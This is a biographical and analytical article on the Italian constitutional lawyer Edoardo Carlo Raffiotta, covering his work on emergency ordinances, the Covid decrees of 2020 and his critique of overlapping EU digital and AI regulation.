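# Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, constitutional lawyer and adviser on Italian AI policy

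## Legal education and university career since 2004

Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta is an Italian constitutional lawyer, an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca and one of thirteen experts who help the Italian government write its national strategy on artificial intelligence. His first books dealt with economic government in Europe and with emergency powers, and he turned to technology later. Constitutional law concerns who may make binding rules, by what kind of act and within what limits, and a government must settle the same questions to regulate AI. Raffiotta came to AI policy through data protection. In 2021 he became an adviser to the Garante, the Italian Data Protection Authority, and a research fellow at Berkeley working on AI and cybersecurity law. He had done such work for about two and a half years when the government formed its committee of AI experts in October 2023.

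### Catania, Bologna, Milan

Raffiotta earned his law degree at the University of Catania in 2004 and his doctorate in constitutional law at the University of Bologna in 2008. He joined the Milan bar, also in 2008. All three dates appear in his profile on the website of ADVANT Nctm, the law firm where he is of counsel, a non-partner role. His entry in The Legal 500, a directory of law firms, gives the same years for the degree and the doctorate.

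The agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. Whole paragraphs of the directory entry appear word for word in *Edoardo Raffiotta*, his page at LCA Studio Legale, a Milan firm he joined in 2022. The University of Milano-Bicocca's profile, *Raffiotta Edoardo Carlo*, matches ADVANT Nctm's biography almost line for line on his government posts. Raffiotta probably wrote the shared text himself. Nothing in it looks implausible, but the copies count as a single source, and it is the only one for his degree, doctorate and bar admission.

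His university posts are better documented, because journals and another university recorded his rank at the time. The directory entry lists him as teaching constitutional law in Bologna's Department of Legal Sciences from 2011 to 2021. MCC's *Edoardo C. Raffiotta*, a speaker's biography from a Hungarian college, calls him a professor there for the whole decade, which overstates his rank for part of that time. In July 2017 the journal of the Italian association of constitutional lawyers published his article on emergency ordinances in comparative law, *Le ordinanze emergenziali nel diritto comparato* (2017), with the byline "Ricercatore", or researcher. Researchers rank below associate professors but also teach, which may explain the biography's loose use of "professor". His paper on the government's Covid measures, *Sulla legittimità dei provvedimenti del Governo a contrasto dell'emergenza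 virale da Coronavirus* (2020), dated 18 March 2020, lists him as associate professor at Bologna, so he was promoted between those two dates.

Raffiotta moved to Milano-Bicocca in 2021 or 2022, more likely in 2021 if the biographies are right that his Bologna teaching ended that year. None of them gives a starting date for the new post. The earliest firm date is 14 December 2022, when the rector of Parma appointed a three-member board to select a researcher in constitutional law. Università di Parma's *Relazione finale* (2023), the board's final report, lists Raffiotta as an associate professor at Milano-Bicocca.

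### Associate professor, qualified as full professor

Raffiotta is still an associate professor at Milano-Bicocca, according to a university page recent enough to mention a government decree of May 2026. His biography on the same page also lists the national scientific qualification as full professor of constitutional law, which readers outside Italy often mistake for a promotion.

Italian universities have two grades of professor, associate (*seconda fascia*) and full (*prima fascia*). Since a 2010 reform, Law 240, an academic normally needs a national qualification for the relevant grade before being appointed to either. A national board in the discipline awards it after examining the candidate's publications and record. The qualification makes its holder eligible when a university opens a selection, but does not guarantee a post. Whether and when a university opens one depends on its budget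 and plans. For example, a call by Università degli Studi di Milano-Bicocca in another legal field was open only to the university's own permanent researchers who already held the associate qualification.

The Parma selection shows that scholars can qualify for a professorship without getting one. The post was a three-year research contract, near the bottom of the academic ladder. One of the nine applicants, a civil servant in the Bologna prefecture (the local office of the interior ministry), had already qualified as associate professor in both constitutional and administrative law. Another, a research fellow at Macerata, had qualified in constitutional law in 2022. Neither had a professorship. Raffiotta is also waiting for a post he has qualified for, in his case a full professorship, but he is much more secure because he already has a permanent job.

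Some of the English-language biographies do not clearly distinguish between qualifying as a full professor and being appointed as one. The Legal 500 entry reads "Appointed as Full Professor of Constitutional Law, he is currently an Associate Professor", which contradicts itself unless "appointed" means "qualified". The Parma report lists Raffiotta as an associate professor in 2022, and the other two board members, Anna Maria Nico of Bari and Alfonso Vuolo of Naples, as full professors. His biographies also credit him with earlier qualifications as associate professor in administrative law and comparative public law. The evidence for these, and for his qualification as full professor, is again his own account, although it appears under the university's name.

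### Teaching and range of research

At Milano-Bicocca he belongs to the Department of Business and Law and teaches two courses, Public Law and Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Law. The law firm LCA Studio Legale also lists administrative law among the subjects he teaches. The university classes him under constitutional and public law, so he teaches AI within that discipline.

According to the shared biography, he also founded the Italian-Spanish Seminar on Constitutional Studies with colleagues at the universities of Granada and Murcia, and has co-directed it since 2011. His interest in Spain also shows in the 2017 article, which has a long series of sections on Spanish emergency law, from the "state of alarm" in the Spanish constitution to the orders of local councils.

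In 2008 Raffiotta worked under contract for the European Commission as its national expert for Italy in a study of consular protection, the help that states give to citizens in difficulty abroad. His first monograph in the Bologna law series, *Il governo multilivello dell'economia* (2013), examined how the shared government of the economy has changed the constitutional state in Europe. He has continued to write on the subject, including a 2024 chapter on the European Central Bank. Between 2016 and 2018, by his own account, he was a legal expert for Italy's transport regulator. He came to public security by studying emergency powers, which include one held by prefects, the interior ministry's representatives in the provinces, under a 1931 public-security code.

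Before the University of Bologna published Raffiotta's second monograph, *Norme d'ordinanza* (2019), on emergency ordinances, the department named three professors to read it, including Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, a comparative lawyer at Florence. Three years later, she and Raffiotta, with Carmelo Fontana, edited an anthology on the legal, economic and social aspects of AI. In 2026 he contributed a chapter to a volume she co-edited on the EU's AI regulation.

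### The ranking of Italian law and the principle of legality

Raffiotta's research on emergencies relies on the doctrine of sources of law, which every Italian law student learns in the first year. A source of law is an act or fact that can create general rules. Sources are ranked, and a lower-ranking source may not contradict a higher-ranking one.

The Constitution ranks highest in Italian law, followed by statutes, which Parliament passes. In urgent cases, Article 77 of the Constitution allows the government to adopt a decree-law, which has the same force as a statute but lapses unless Parliament converts it into one within 60 days. Administrative acts rank lower and range from ministerial regulations to a mayor's order closing a street. They include the prime ministerial decree, or DPCM after its Italian initials, which is issued by the President of the Council of Ministers, as Italy calls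 its prime minister. DPCMs can cover very different subjects, and have been used to restrict the movement of the whole population in 2020 and to appoint Raffiotta to a committee in 2023 and 2026.

In mid-March 2020, the rules forbade someone in Bologna to visit a friend in another town. Article 16 of the Constitution protects freedom of movement but allows limits for reasons of health or security. On 23 February the government had adopted decree-law no. 6. Its first article listed the measures the authorities could take against the epidemic, some of which limited rights, and its third article left it to the prime minister to put them into effect. Parliament converted the decree-law into law on 5 March. The prime minister set out the restrictions in detail in six decrees issued between 25 February and 11 March.

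Each layer depended on the one above, so the six decrees would have lost the authority they invoked if Parliament had let the decree-law lapse. As Raffiotta pointed out that month, a citizen who thought a restriction disproportionate could go to an administrative court, or raise the matter before a criminal judge if charged with breaking the rule. If the fault lay in the decree-law itself, the judge would have to refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

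The principle of legality governs the relation between the administration and the levels above it. A public authority may act only on a basis laid down by law, whereas private persons may do whatever no rule forbids. In his comparative article, Raffiotta quotes the sentence in Austria's constitution that sets out the principle: the state may carry on its entire administration only on the basis of statutes. A prime minister can therefore stop someone in Bologna from travelling only if a statute, or an act with the force of one, gives the prime minister the power to restrict travel.

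Italian lawyers distinguish two readings of legality, which differ in how much that statute must contain. On the formal reading, the statute need only confer the power. On the substantive reading, it must also set limits against which a court can review the act. This difference decided a 2011 case about mayors. A provision of the local government code let them issue ordinances on public safety in urgent and unforeseen situations and, because of the word *anche* ("also"), in other situations too. The provision met the formal requirement, but the Constitutional Court struck out the word in its judgment no. 115. In Raffiotta's reading of the judgment, an emergency sets the limits of an emergency power even where the statute leaves its content open, but without an emergency nothing limited the mayors' power.

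Emergency ordinances fit badly into this scheme. An ordinance is an administrative act and ranks below statute, yet its authorising statute may allow it to depart from other statutes. Unlike a decree-law, it does not go to Parliament for confirmation. The jurist Giuseppe Morbidelli explains the problem in his preface to *Norme d'ordinanza*. A decree-law can depart from a statute without upsetting the ordinary doctrine because the two have equal rank, but when a mayor's or minister's ordinance does so, the primacy of statute over administrative acts seems to give way. Saraceno (2025) links this difficulty to the choice to let the ordinary legislature, which itself ranks below the Constitution, provide for a further state of exception. The Constitution does not mention these ordinances, which Italian authorities were issuing long before it existed.

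## Research on emergency powers, 2017 to 2020

An Italian mayor, minister or special commissioner can sometimes set aside a statute by signing an administrative act. Article 25 of the 2018 civil protection code, for example, allows ordinances that depart from "any provision in force", as long as they respect EU law and the general principles of the legal order. Emergency ordinances have departed from tax, planning and building law, and from the civil code. Raffiotta developed an explanation of how this can be lawful in a 2017 article and a 2019 book, and applied it to the Covid restrictions in March 2020. He argues that the ordinance is a source of law ranking below statute, and that the statute authorising it also permits the departure.

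### The comparison with France and Spain

The word *ordinanza* is hard to translate. In France an *ordonnance* may have the force of statute, and in Spain the closest match is usually the *reglamento de necesidad*, or regulation of necessity. In the 2017 article, Raffiotta therefore compared acts by what they do rather than by name. He looked for acts that a government or local authority adopts to deal with an unforeseen event, without a statute fixing their content in advance or a parliament confirming them afterwards.

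Most of the European constitutions he surveyed keep emergency powers under parliamentary control. In Lithuania parliament declares the state of emergency, and in Poland it must approve the measures the government takes. The French constitution is an exception, because Article 16 lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require when a grave and immediate threat interrupts the regular working of the state. The Italian Constitution has no comparable provision, but ordinary statutes in Italy, France and Spain give open-ended powers to ministers, prefects or mayors. A Spanish law of 1985 lets mayors take the necessary measures in a catastrophe. In 2003 the Spanish Supreme Court required such measures to be based on objective evidence of the danger and suited to it.

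Raffiotta traces these powers to the French Charter of 1814, which let the king issue ordinances for the security of the state. Charles X used such ordinances to suppress the freedom of the press, and the constitution adopted after the July 1830 revolution barred the king from ever suspending the laws. The Statuto albertino, Italy's constitution before the current one, copied the ban in Article 6, but Italian governments kept issuing ordinances.

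The best-known defence of the practice followed the earthquake that struck Messina and Reggio Calabria on 28 December 1908. The government issued emergency decrees without legal authorisation, most of them departing from statute, and Parliament ratified them about two weeks later. In 1909, the jurist Santi Romano justified the decrees on grounds of necessity. He argued that necessity is a state of affairs that rules made in advance cannot govern, and that it is therefore a source of law in its own right.

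Raffiotta found that emergency measures in all three countries often lay down rules instead of settling single cases, and that they can restrict constitutional rights, subject to court review. He also found that governments tend to keep the powers after the emergency ends. For a time, Italy allowed ordinances for "major events", where nothing unforeseen had happened, and he calls this an evident abuse. He still concludes that the power is necessary. Critics who fear authoritarian drift point to the Weimar Republic, whose constitution gave the president emergency powers, but Raffiotta blames its collapse on weak institutions and politics rather than on emergency ordinances themselves.

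The comparison does not establish that much, because Raffiotta chose three countries that resembled one another. He also says that Germany has no equivalent of the Italian ordinance and keeps emergency measures under close parliamentary control.

### The argument of *Norme d'ordinanza*

Raffiotta began the 2019 book suspecting that people who write about emergency ordinances have not always read them. He examined ordinances issued by mayors, prefects, ministers and commissioners to see what these measures did in practice, and added the United States to the comparison.

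Raffiotta separates emergency ordinances from *atti necessitati*, or "necessitated acts". Authorities adopt both under pressure of events, but a statute fixes the content of necessitated acts. For example, when an authority urgently occupies land before an expropriation is complete, the expropriation code already determines what it may do. A statute on ordinances specifies only the occasion, such as urgency or grave necessity, and a broad field, such as health or the environment, and leaves the choice of measure to the official. This distinction became important in 2021, when the Constitutional Court had to classify the Covid decrees.

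Italian lawyers traditionally distinguish acts that lay down rules from acts that deal with a single case. Raffiotta classifies an act by its content, whatever its name or the procedure used to adopt it. The Constitution fixes the list of primary sources of law, but the legislature may create new secondary ones, so an act can be a source of law without being called a "regulation".

An ordinance that relaxes building rules in an earthquake zone, for example, is general because it applies to anyone who builds there, including people the official cannot identify in advance. It is abstract because it covers a type of conduct, and builders and officials can apply it repeatedly until it lapses. Raffiotta argues that an ordinance with limited reach can still be law, as an amnesty is. It is harder to show that the ordinance innovates, meaning that it changes the law, because it repeals nothing. The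 ordinary building rules stay in force elsewhere and apply again in the zone once the ordinance ends. He replies that suspending a rule in one area for a time still changes the law there for that time.

The Constitutional Court had taken the opposite view in judgment no. 4 of 1977, in a case about a prefect's powers and the right to strike. It held that such ordinances, "even if and when (possibly) normative", are not sources of law, because they do not innovate. In its view, they remain administrative acts whether they address one person or many. Most scholars agree with the Court. Livio Paladin excluded ordinances because their effects are temporary. Andrea Morrone, one of the three professors who read the book for the department, also classes them as administrative acts. Raffiotta answers that the Court itself did not rule out normative effects, and that an act can be administrative in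 form and normative in substance.

The debate over how to classify ordinances has been long, but Raffiotta accepts that his classification has no major consequences for the limits on them or the remedies against them, since an administrative court can annul an unlawful ordinance either way. The classification is mainly useful as a description, because people in an earthquake zone have to follow an ordinance as they would any other rule.

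Classifying ordinances as secondary sources also doesn't explain how they can prevail over statutes, because secondary sources rank below statutes too. Raffiotta's explanation relies on the statute that authorises the ordinance, and he compares this to delegification. In that procedure, Parliament passes a statute that lets the government regulate a matter previously governed by statute. That same statute, rather than the government's regulation, repeals the earlier ones once the regulation takes effect. In his preface, Giuseppe Morbidelli adapts the idea to ordinances, saying that the authorising statute itself keeps other statutes from applying in one area and for a limited time, and the ordinance fills the gap.

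However, few statutes provide for this openly. Civil protection law does, but the public-security code of 1931 mentions only "indispensable measures", and other laws refer to "contingent and urgent ordinances". For these, Raffiotta goes back to Romano. He argues that the emergency completes the statute and justifies whatever is needed to overcome the crisis.

Raffiotta follows Romano only in part. He holds that under the republican Constitution the power comes from statute. Where the statute does not specify the measures, the facts of the emergency limit them, because the statute authorises only what the particular event requires. The matter must be too urgent for ordinary procedures, so officials may not use ordinances against foreseeable or permanent problems. A court can then compare the measure with the event.

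That boundary depends on how the emergency is defined, and Raffiotta's American examples show how far governments can stretch the definition. New York State had issued 121 emergency orders by 2006 under its single declaration of 11 September 2001. When Raffiotta was writing, successive presidents had renewed the federal declaration every year, most recently in September 2018. He observes that a response to one attack had by then become a power to act against Islamist terrorism in general. In such a case, the facts do little to limit the government's powers, and citizens depend on a court's willingness to find that the emergency has ended.

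### The Constitutional Court's conditions

The Constitutional Court has set more definite limits. In judgment no. 8 of 1956 it upheld the prefects' power under the 1931 code, but listed four conditions for its use:

- The ordinance lasts only as long as necessity and urgency require.
- The authority gives adequate reasons for it.
- The authority publishes it effectively, unless it concerns an individual.
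- Its content conforms to the principles of the legal order.

The Court addressed this list to Parliament, which did nothing, and some lower courts went on accepting ordinances that violated constitutional rights. In judgment no. 26 of 1961 the Court therefore struck down the prefects' power in so far as it allowed ordinances that disregarded the principles of the legal order. (Raffiotta's Covid article credits the four conditions to the 1961 judgment; his book traces them, correctly, to 1956.)

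The 1961 judgment also dealt with matters that the Constitution reserves to statute. Furno (2021) recalls in *Costituzione, fonti del diritto ed ordinanze emergenziali* that the Court distinguished two cases. Where the Constitution requires the statute itself to regulate a matter, an ordinance may not depart from the statute. Where it requires only a basis in statute, an ordinance is allowed if the statute adequately limits the official's discretion. In 1995 the Court applied its conditions to an environmental emergency in Puglia and annulled ordinances that gave only generic lists of the laws they might set aside.

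The jurist Costantino Mortati had complained early on that the four conditions were incomplete and unclear. Raffiotta adds adequacy, proportionality and the protection of legitimate expectations, principles that came into Italian administrative law from the European courts. His theory depends most on proportionality, because a court needs that test to compare a measure with the event that prompted it.

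The 2011 judgment on mayors' ordinances is harder to reconcile with the theory. The Court held that a statute must determine the content of a power and how it is exercised, not just name the interest it serves, so that administrative action keeps some legislative cover, even if that cover is elastic. In Raffiotta's view, the fault in that case was the lack of any emergency. But the Court applied the principle to every grant of administrative power, and in 2020 it became an argument against the Covid decrees.

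### The Covid decrees of March 2020

In his article on the restrictions, finished on 18 March 2020, Raffiotta counted five decree-laws, six prime ministerial decrees, eight ordinances of the health minister, ten of the head of the Civil Protection Department and one of the prime minister. These 30 acts were issued in under seven weeks and do not include the many adopted by regions, municipalities and other ministers.

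Raffiotta thought most of these measures raised no formal problem, because older statutes plainly authorised them. The dispute concerned the six prime ministerial decrees (DPCMs) based on decree-law 6/2020. He had no doubt that they were emergency ordinances, despite their different name. The decree-law allowed the prime minister to regulate an emergency with measures that it did not fully define, and Raffiotta thought this satisfied the principle of legality.

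Michele Ainis, writing in *la Repubblica*, held that only a statute could restrict movement. Article 16 of the Constitution does refer to limits that "the law" establishes. Raffiotta replied that the article requires a basis in statute and leaves the restriction itself to the administration. Otherwise, he argued, every order that a mayor, prefect or minister had issued to limit movement in earlier crises would be invalid. He also rejected the view that the restrictions needed a judge's approval, because he thought it confused freedom of movement with the personal liberty that Article 13 protects.

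His appeal to past practice shows how disruptive the stricter reading would be, but does not show that it is wrong. Furno reports that scholars still disagree about how much Article 16 leaves to the administration, though a 1964 judgment of the Court supports the more permissive reading. Even on that reading, the 1961 judgment requires the statute to limit the official's discretion.

Giuseppe Tropea used the 2011 judgment to argue that decree-law 6/2020 had not defined some of the powers precisely enough. Raffiotta conceded that the decree-law, whose Article 2 allowed unspecified "further measures", could have set clearer limits. But he argued that no legislature can list in advance the measures needed against an unknown pandemic, and that the pandemic itself limited what the government could do.

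Francesco Clementi argued in *Il Sole 24 Ore* that a government restricting liberties should use a decree-law, which must go to Parliament, rather than a DPCM. Raffiotta thought decree-laws were too rigid for needs that changed daily and varied by place, at a time when Parliament was struggling to meet. Later practice weakens this reply. Furno notes that from April 2021 Mario Draghi's government wrote the detailed restrictions into decree-laws, although these still referred back to earlier DPCMs.

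Raffiotta found freedom of assembly a harder issue, because Article 17 lets the authorities ban particular meetings in public places, whereas the decrees banned them in general. He argued that the bans were really aimed at crowding and so should be classed with the limits on movement. The precedents he mentioned included interior minister Francesco Cossiga's month-long ban on meetings in Rome in 1977, which constitutional lawyers had strongly criticised.

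Raffiotta defended only the formal legality of the decrees and accepted that courts might strike down some measures as disproportionate. A court in Marche had already suspended a regional order closing schools, while one in Campania had let strict regional limits on movement stand. He added that any rulings against the government's measures would only confirm his thesis. Such rulings would confirm that courts could review the decrees, but would not show that the decrees were emergency ordinances, because courts can review any administrative act.

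### Judgment 198/2021 and later assessments

The Constitutional Court ruled on the legal basis of the DPCMs in October 2021, after a justice of the peace in Frosinone questioned it. The court's *Sentenza 198/2021* (2021) lists challenged provisions from decree-laws no. 6/2020 and no. 19/2020. The government adopted the second on 25 March 2020, a week after Raffiotta finished his article.

The Court upheld decree-law 19/2020. According to the headnote in GiustAmm's *Sulla mancata attribuzione di potestà legislativa al Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2021), the decree-law gave the prime minister neither legislative power nor the extraordinary powers that the Constitution reserves for war, but only the task of implementing it through sufficiently defined administrative acts. That finding does not cover decree-law 6/2020, which Raffiotta had defended.

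The Court also classified the decrees differently, as *atti necessitati*, the category that Raffiotta distinguishes from emergency ordinances in his book. Sboro (2022), in *State of emergency, compulsory acts and emergency orders*, finds this consistent with the Court's earlier case law, which reserves the ordinance power for situations that defined powers cannot meet. Lamberti (2022), in *La Corte costituzionale e il salvataggio forzato dei DPCM*, criticises the classification and calls the judgment a "forced rescue" of the decrees.

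Raffiotta's classification may still suit the first weeks of the pandemic. His test is whether the statute fixes the content of the measures. He had admitted that decree-law 6/2020 left part of that content open, while the Court relied on the fact that decree-law 19/2020 defined it sufficiently. By his test, the decrees of February and March could be ordinances and the later ones necessitated acts. Even so, he was too confident in seeing no room for doubt.

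Cavino (2021) had already questioned Raffiotta's wider theory in *Appunti sui limiti territoriali all'esercizio del potere di ordinanza*. He agrees with Raffiotta that the authorising statute, not the ordinance, creates the exception to other statutes, and uses the same comparison with delegification. But he finds it more persuasive that ordinances are not sources of law. He argues that a regulation, however short-lived, becomes a stable part of the legal order, whereas an ordinance breaks with that order and can only suspend its rules for a time. He adds that Raffiotta's position in substance repeats one that Giuseppino Treves took in 1956, when commenting on the Court's first judgment on the subject.

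Cavino also questions the territorial reach of ordinances. In 1956 the Court accepted the prefects' ordinances partly because they applied only within each prefect's area. Giuseppe Ugo Rescigno later argued that the decree-law is the only instrument the Constitution gives the government for setting aside statutes nationwide in an emergency. Parliament has since created several ordinance powers that can cover all of Italy, including the health minister's, but Cavino doubts that they are legitimate for an emergency like Covid. Raffiotta's definition ties an ordinance to the territory the emergency affects, which in March 2020 was the whole country.

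## The move to data protection, cybersecurity and AI law, 2021 to 2026

Raffiotta started advising the Garante in March 2021, a year after he finished his article on the Covid restrictions. According to The Legal 500, he stayed until October 2023, when he joined the government's committee of AI experts. In December 2021 he began a fellowship at Berkeley's public-law research centre. MCC describes its subject as the legal effects of AI applications and the development of regulation in the EU and the United States. A year later LCA Studio Legale hired him to strengthen its work on AI, data protection and cybersecurity. Since then he has practised the law he writes about, which is relevant to his complaints about its cost to companies.

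His biographies do not explain why he changed field or what he advised the Garante on, but his articles from 2022 show why he thought the new subjects concerned constitutional lawyers.

### First writings on identity, cybersecurity and data

His earliest publication on AI appears to be *Intelligenza Artificiale, strumenti di identificazione e tutela dell'identità*, an article with Massimiliano Baroni that the *BioLaw Journal* put online on 10 March 2022. Raffiotta and Baroni argue that AI blurs the line between identifying people and knowing who they are. Identification now relies on data, and anyone who analyses enough data can reconstruct a person's digital identity. They picture the EU's system of protection as an equilateral triangle, with cybersecurity, data protection and AI regulation as its sides. *AI Anthology*, his anthology with Cerrina Feroni and Fontana, followed in July and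 includes his chapter on AI in public administration.

In *Cybersecurity regulation in the European Union and the issues of constitutional law* (2022), Raffiotta gives two constitutional reasons for studying cyber-attacks. Attackers who steal or destroy data harm the constitutional rights of citizens and businesses, and some attackers, including governments, want to destabilise other states. But he criticises public authorities for intervening too much in business in the name of security.

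In 2023 Raffiotta extended that criticism to EU digital law as a whole in *Dalla self-regulation alla over-regulation in ambito digitale*, calling the problem over-regulation. He predicted that the AI Act, then still a draft, would overlap with existing rules on data and online services, and that the difficulty of coordinating them could make European companies less competitive. In a section heading, he called over-regulation a "(strange)" attempt by the EU to acquire a role in technology.

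The following year he wrote about technology as a means of protecting rights. *Intelligenza artificiale e dati sintetici* (2024) is about synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. A hospital could give researchers synthetic patient records, and the researchers should reach the same conclusions as they would from the originals. In one method, a neural network produces fake records while a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve through training.

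Raffiotta sees synthetic data as a way to reconcile the free movement of data with privacy, though he says the technique needs more practical development. Synthetic records that follow the originals closely are more useful to researchers but may reveal more about real patients.

He did this work as part of a publicly funded research project on turning AI from a cause of gender discrimination into a tool against it. He also published *Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Gender Equality* (2024).

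### Too many rules and too many authorities

Raffiotta gives the fullest version of his argument in *Shaping Europe's Digital Future Through a Change of Perspective*, published in February 2026 in a *BioLaw Journal* issue dated 2025. He starts from the laws that followed the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They include the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act for online platforms, the Data Act on data sharing, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, and the AI Act. Several of these laws can apply to the same product, and no general clause settles which prevails when they conflict.

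In 2019 Italy created a "national cybersecurity perimeter" by decree-law to protect the networks on which essential state functions depend. The government then filled in the details with four prime ministerial decrees and a presidential decree, all of which apply alongside EU rules.

A company under several overlapping regimes may be unable to work out in advance what it has to do. Raffiotta argues that the rules then stop guiding its conduct and become something it negotiates with the authorities afterwards. Small firms suffer most because they have no compliance departments. He thinks the people the rules protect also lose, since a right is effective only if others can know what it requires of them. He adds that each obligation may be proportionate on its own, but together they place an excessive burden on the same firm.

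His second complaint is about enforcement. Every member state has its own data protection authority, and Germany has authorities in its 16 Länder as well as a federal one. The AI Act added an AI Office in Brussels, three advisory bodies and more national authorities, two of them in Italy. These bodies may interpret a provision differently or disagree about which of them has jurisdiction. Member states also apply EU law at different speeds. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 that had not fully transposed NIS2. Raffiotta calls the result "polycentric irresponsibility" because so many bodies share the work that none is accountable for the incoherence of the whole system.

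The figures are the weakest part of the article. He writes that compliance can cost small and medium-sized firms up to 12% of revenue, compared with 5% in the United States, and that 40 of 141 European "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) have moved abroad since 2008. He gives no specific source for either claim. In the first, he compares a European maximum with an American number that may be an average. The second does not show that regulation drove the companies away, since start-ups also move to be near investors or customers. A further estimate, that compliance can take up to 30% of a tech company's resources, comes from an industry association, the European Tech Alliance. He has better support in the Commission's own 2025 report on its digital targets, in which the Commission blames fragmented markets and excessively complex rules for slowing innovation.

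Some of his evidence points to too little enforcement rather than too much regulation. He cites a survey of 1,048 data protection professionals by the campaign group noyb, which concluded that breaking the GDPR still makes economic sense for companies, partly because authorities enforce it weakly and unevenly. He also cites French fines on Google as a sign that even large companies struggle to understand the rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. But in January 2022 the French authority had already fined Google €150 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, which a company can do because tracking is profitable, even when the rule is clear.

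### A data breach under three laws

Raffiotta illustrates the overlap with a data breach in which attackers copy patient records from a hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis. The hospital must report the attack under the cybersecurity rules. Under European guidelines, it must separately notify the data protection authority because the attackers took personal data. If the AI system caused the breach, Raffiotta argues, Article 73 of the AI Act calls for a third report, to the national authority that supervises AI products on the market.

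The deadlines differ too. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, the GDPR normally requires notification within 72 hours, and the AI Act generally allows up to 15 days. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act in some cases narrows its reporting duty if another law already imposes an equivalent one. But it still requires reports of violations of fundamental rights, which include data protection under EU law.

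The third report will be rarer than the example suggests, because Article 73 covers only serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and an ordinary theft of records would not trigger it. The authorities also need the information for different reasons. The cybersecurity agency has to help contain the attack, while the data protection authority has to check that the hospital protects its patients and warns them where necessary. Raffiotta suggests unified notifications, and sending a single report to every authority would save the hospital time without removing any of these protections. The example therefore supports better coordination more than it supports fewer obligations.

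Impact assessments raise a similar problem. The GDPR requires an assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, and the AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. Raffiotta accepts that the two assessments have different purposes and that the AI Act lets its own assessment complete the GDPR one. He objects to the remaining duplication, such as the requirement that public bodies register a summary of each.

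He objects more strongly to how the AI Act measures risk in medical devices. EU device law sorts products into four classes by criteria such as how invasive they are and how long patients use them. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk whenever the device needs a third-party assessment. He argues that this rule ignores the actual danger to patients. He also cites a survey of more than 470 device companies in which over half said they were giving Europe lower priority for new products. But the survey dates from 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it reflects the burden of device law alone.

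He also objects to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Raffiotta argues that this departs from the original plan to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That plan is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use to classify. Providers can also contest the presumption, so it is less rigid than he implies.

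### The EU Charter and his proposals for reform

Raffiotta looks for a common standard in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data, Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence, and be necessary and proportionate.

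Raffiotta thinks regulators tend to assume privacy comes first. He wants them to explain in their guidelines and decisions how they have weighed it against other rights, and whether a less restrictive technical measure would protect people equally well. If several interpretations respect rights equally, he thinks regulators should prefer the one that leaves the most room for research and innovation.

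The case law supports him only in part. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice weighed a person's privacy against the public's interest in information. But in *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige*, it rejected the general retention of communications data. Raffiotta accepts that the Court starts from reinforced protection of private life, and he notes that it allows restrictions on business freedom to protect other rights. Regulators who adopted his method might reach the same decisions but give better reasons for them.

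The method also conflicts with his complaint about legal certainty. He wants case-by-case balancing, with providers and platforms taking more responsibility and authorities checking the result afterwards. He would also abolish automatic measures of risk, such as the computing threshold. A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross a numerical threshold, but cannot be sure how an authority will later judge its balancing of rights. Small firms, which he most wants to help, would find that uncertainty hardest to manage.

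He also proposes adding "innovation" and "economic growth" to the text of the GDPR, where he says neither term appears. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data to a minimum, but AI developers need large data sets, so he suggests exemptions justified in advance. Under his proposals, websites would not need consent for cookies that improve browsing without intruding on privacy, and AI systems could move to a lower risk category when new safeguards made them safer. The Commission would test each new digital law for coherence with existing ones, and some of the most troublesome obligations would expire or come up for review. He also wants more public investment in skills and in helping small firms and public bodies comply, because otherwise only large companies will be able to afford to comply.

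Raffiotta recommends learning from Japan, which relies on sectoral laws and non-binding guidelines, and from the "wait-and-see" approach of Britain and South Korea. South Korea is no longer a good example, since its general AI law took effect in January 2026.

He doubts that other countries will copy EU standards unless the EU shows at home that it can enforce them without discouraging innovation. His 2026 chapter on AI governance, listed by the University of Milano-Bicocca, is about European rules and the global need for technologies that can work together.

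His most far-reaching proposal is to reduce the number of authorities, give governments a stronger role and make the Commission the only central interpreter of EU digital rules. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, currently issues guidance on the GDPR. Raffiotta argues that this task belongs to the Commission because the treaties already make it responsible for overseeing the application of EU law.

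A single interpreter would probably give more consistent answers. But Article 8 of the Charter, on which Raffiotta relies for his balancing method, requires an independent authority to supervise compliance with data protection rules. The Commission proposes the EU's digital laws and also pursues economic goals such as competitiveness. Raffiotta points out that the Court of Justice can review the Commission's actions, but judicial review does not replace supervision by an independent regulator.

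### Regulation, innovation and the EU's simplification plans

The economic evidence on how regulation affects innovation is mixed. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, argue that the effect depends on what a government regulates and how. One of their examples is GSM, a European mobile phone standard. The EU made it mandatory while several standards competed in the United States, and in the 1990s Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment.

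They also discuss the economist Michael Porter's 1991 argument that strict environmental rules can encourage innovation. Later studies reasonably support the claims that such rules redirect innovation and prompt some that would not otherwise happen. Economists disagree more about whether the rules make companies more productive overall.

These examples are hard to apply to digital law. GSM gave manufacturers a common standard to build for, whereas the laws Raffiotta criticises mostly impose duties on products and services. Meyers and de Streel acknowledge that in digital technology the EU has often exported its rules without producing globally competitive companies. The GDPR did not create the thriving European privacy-technology sector that legislators wanted, and Meyers and de Streel cite research suggesting it shifted companies from radical to incremental innovation.

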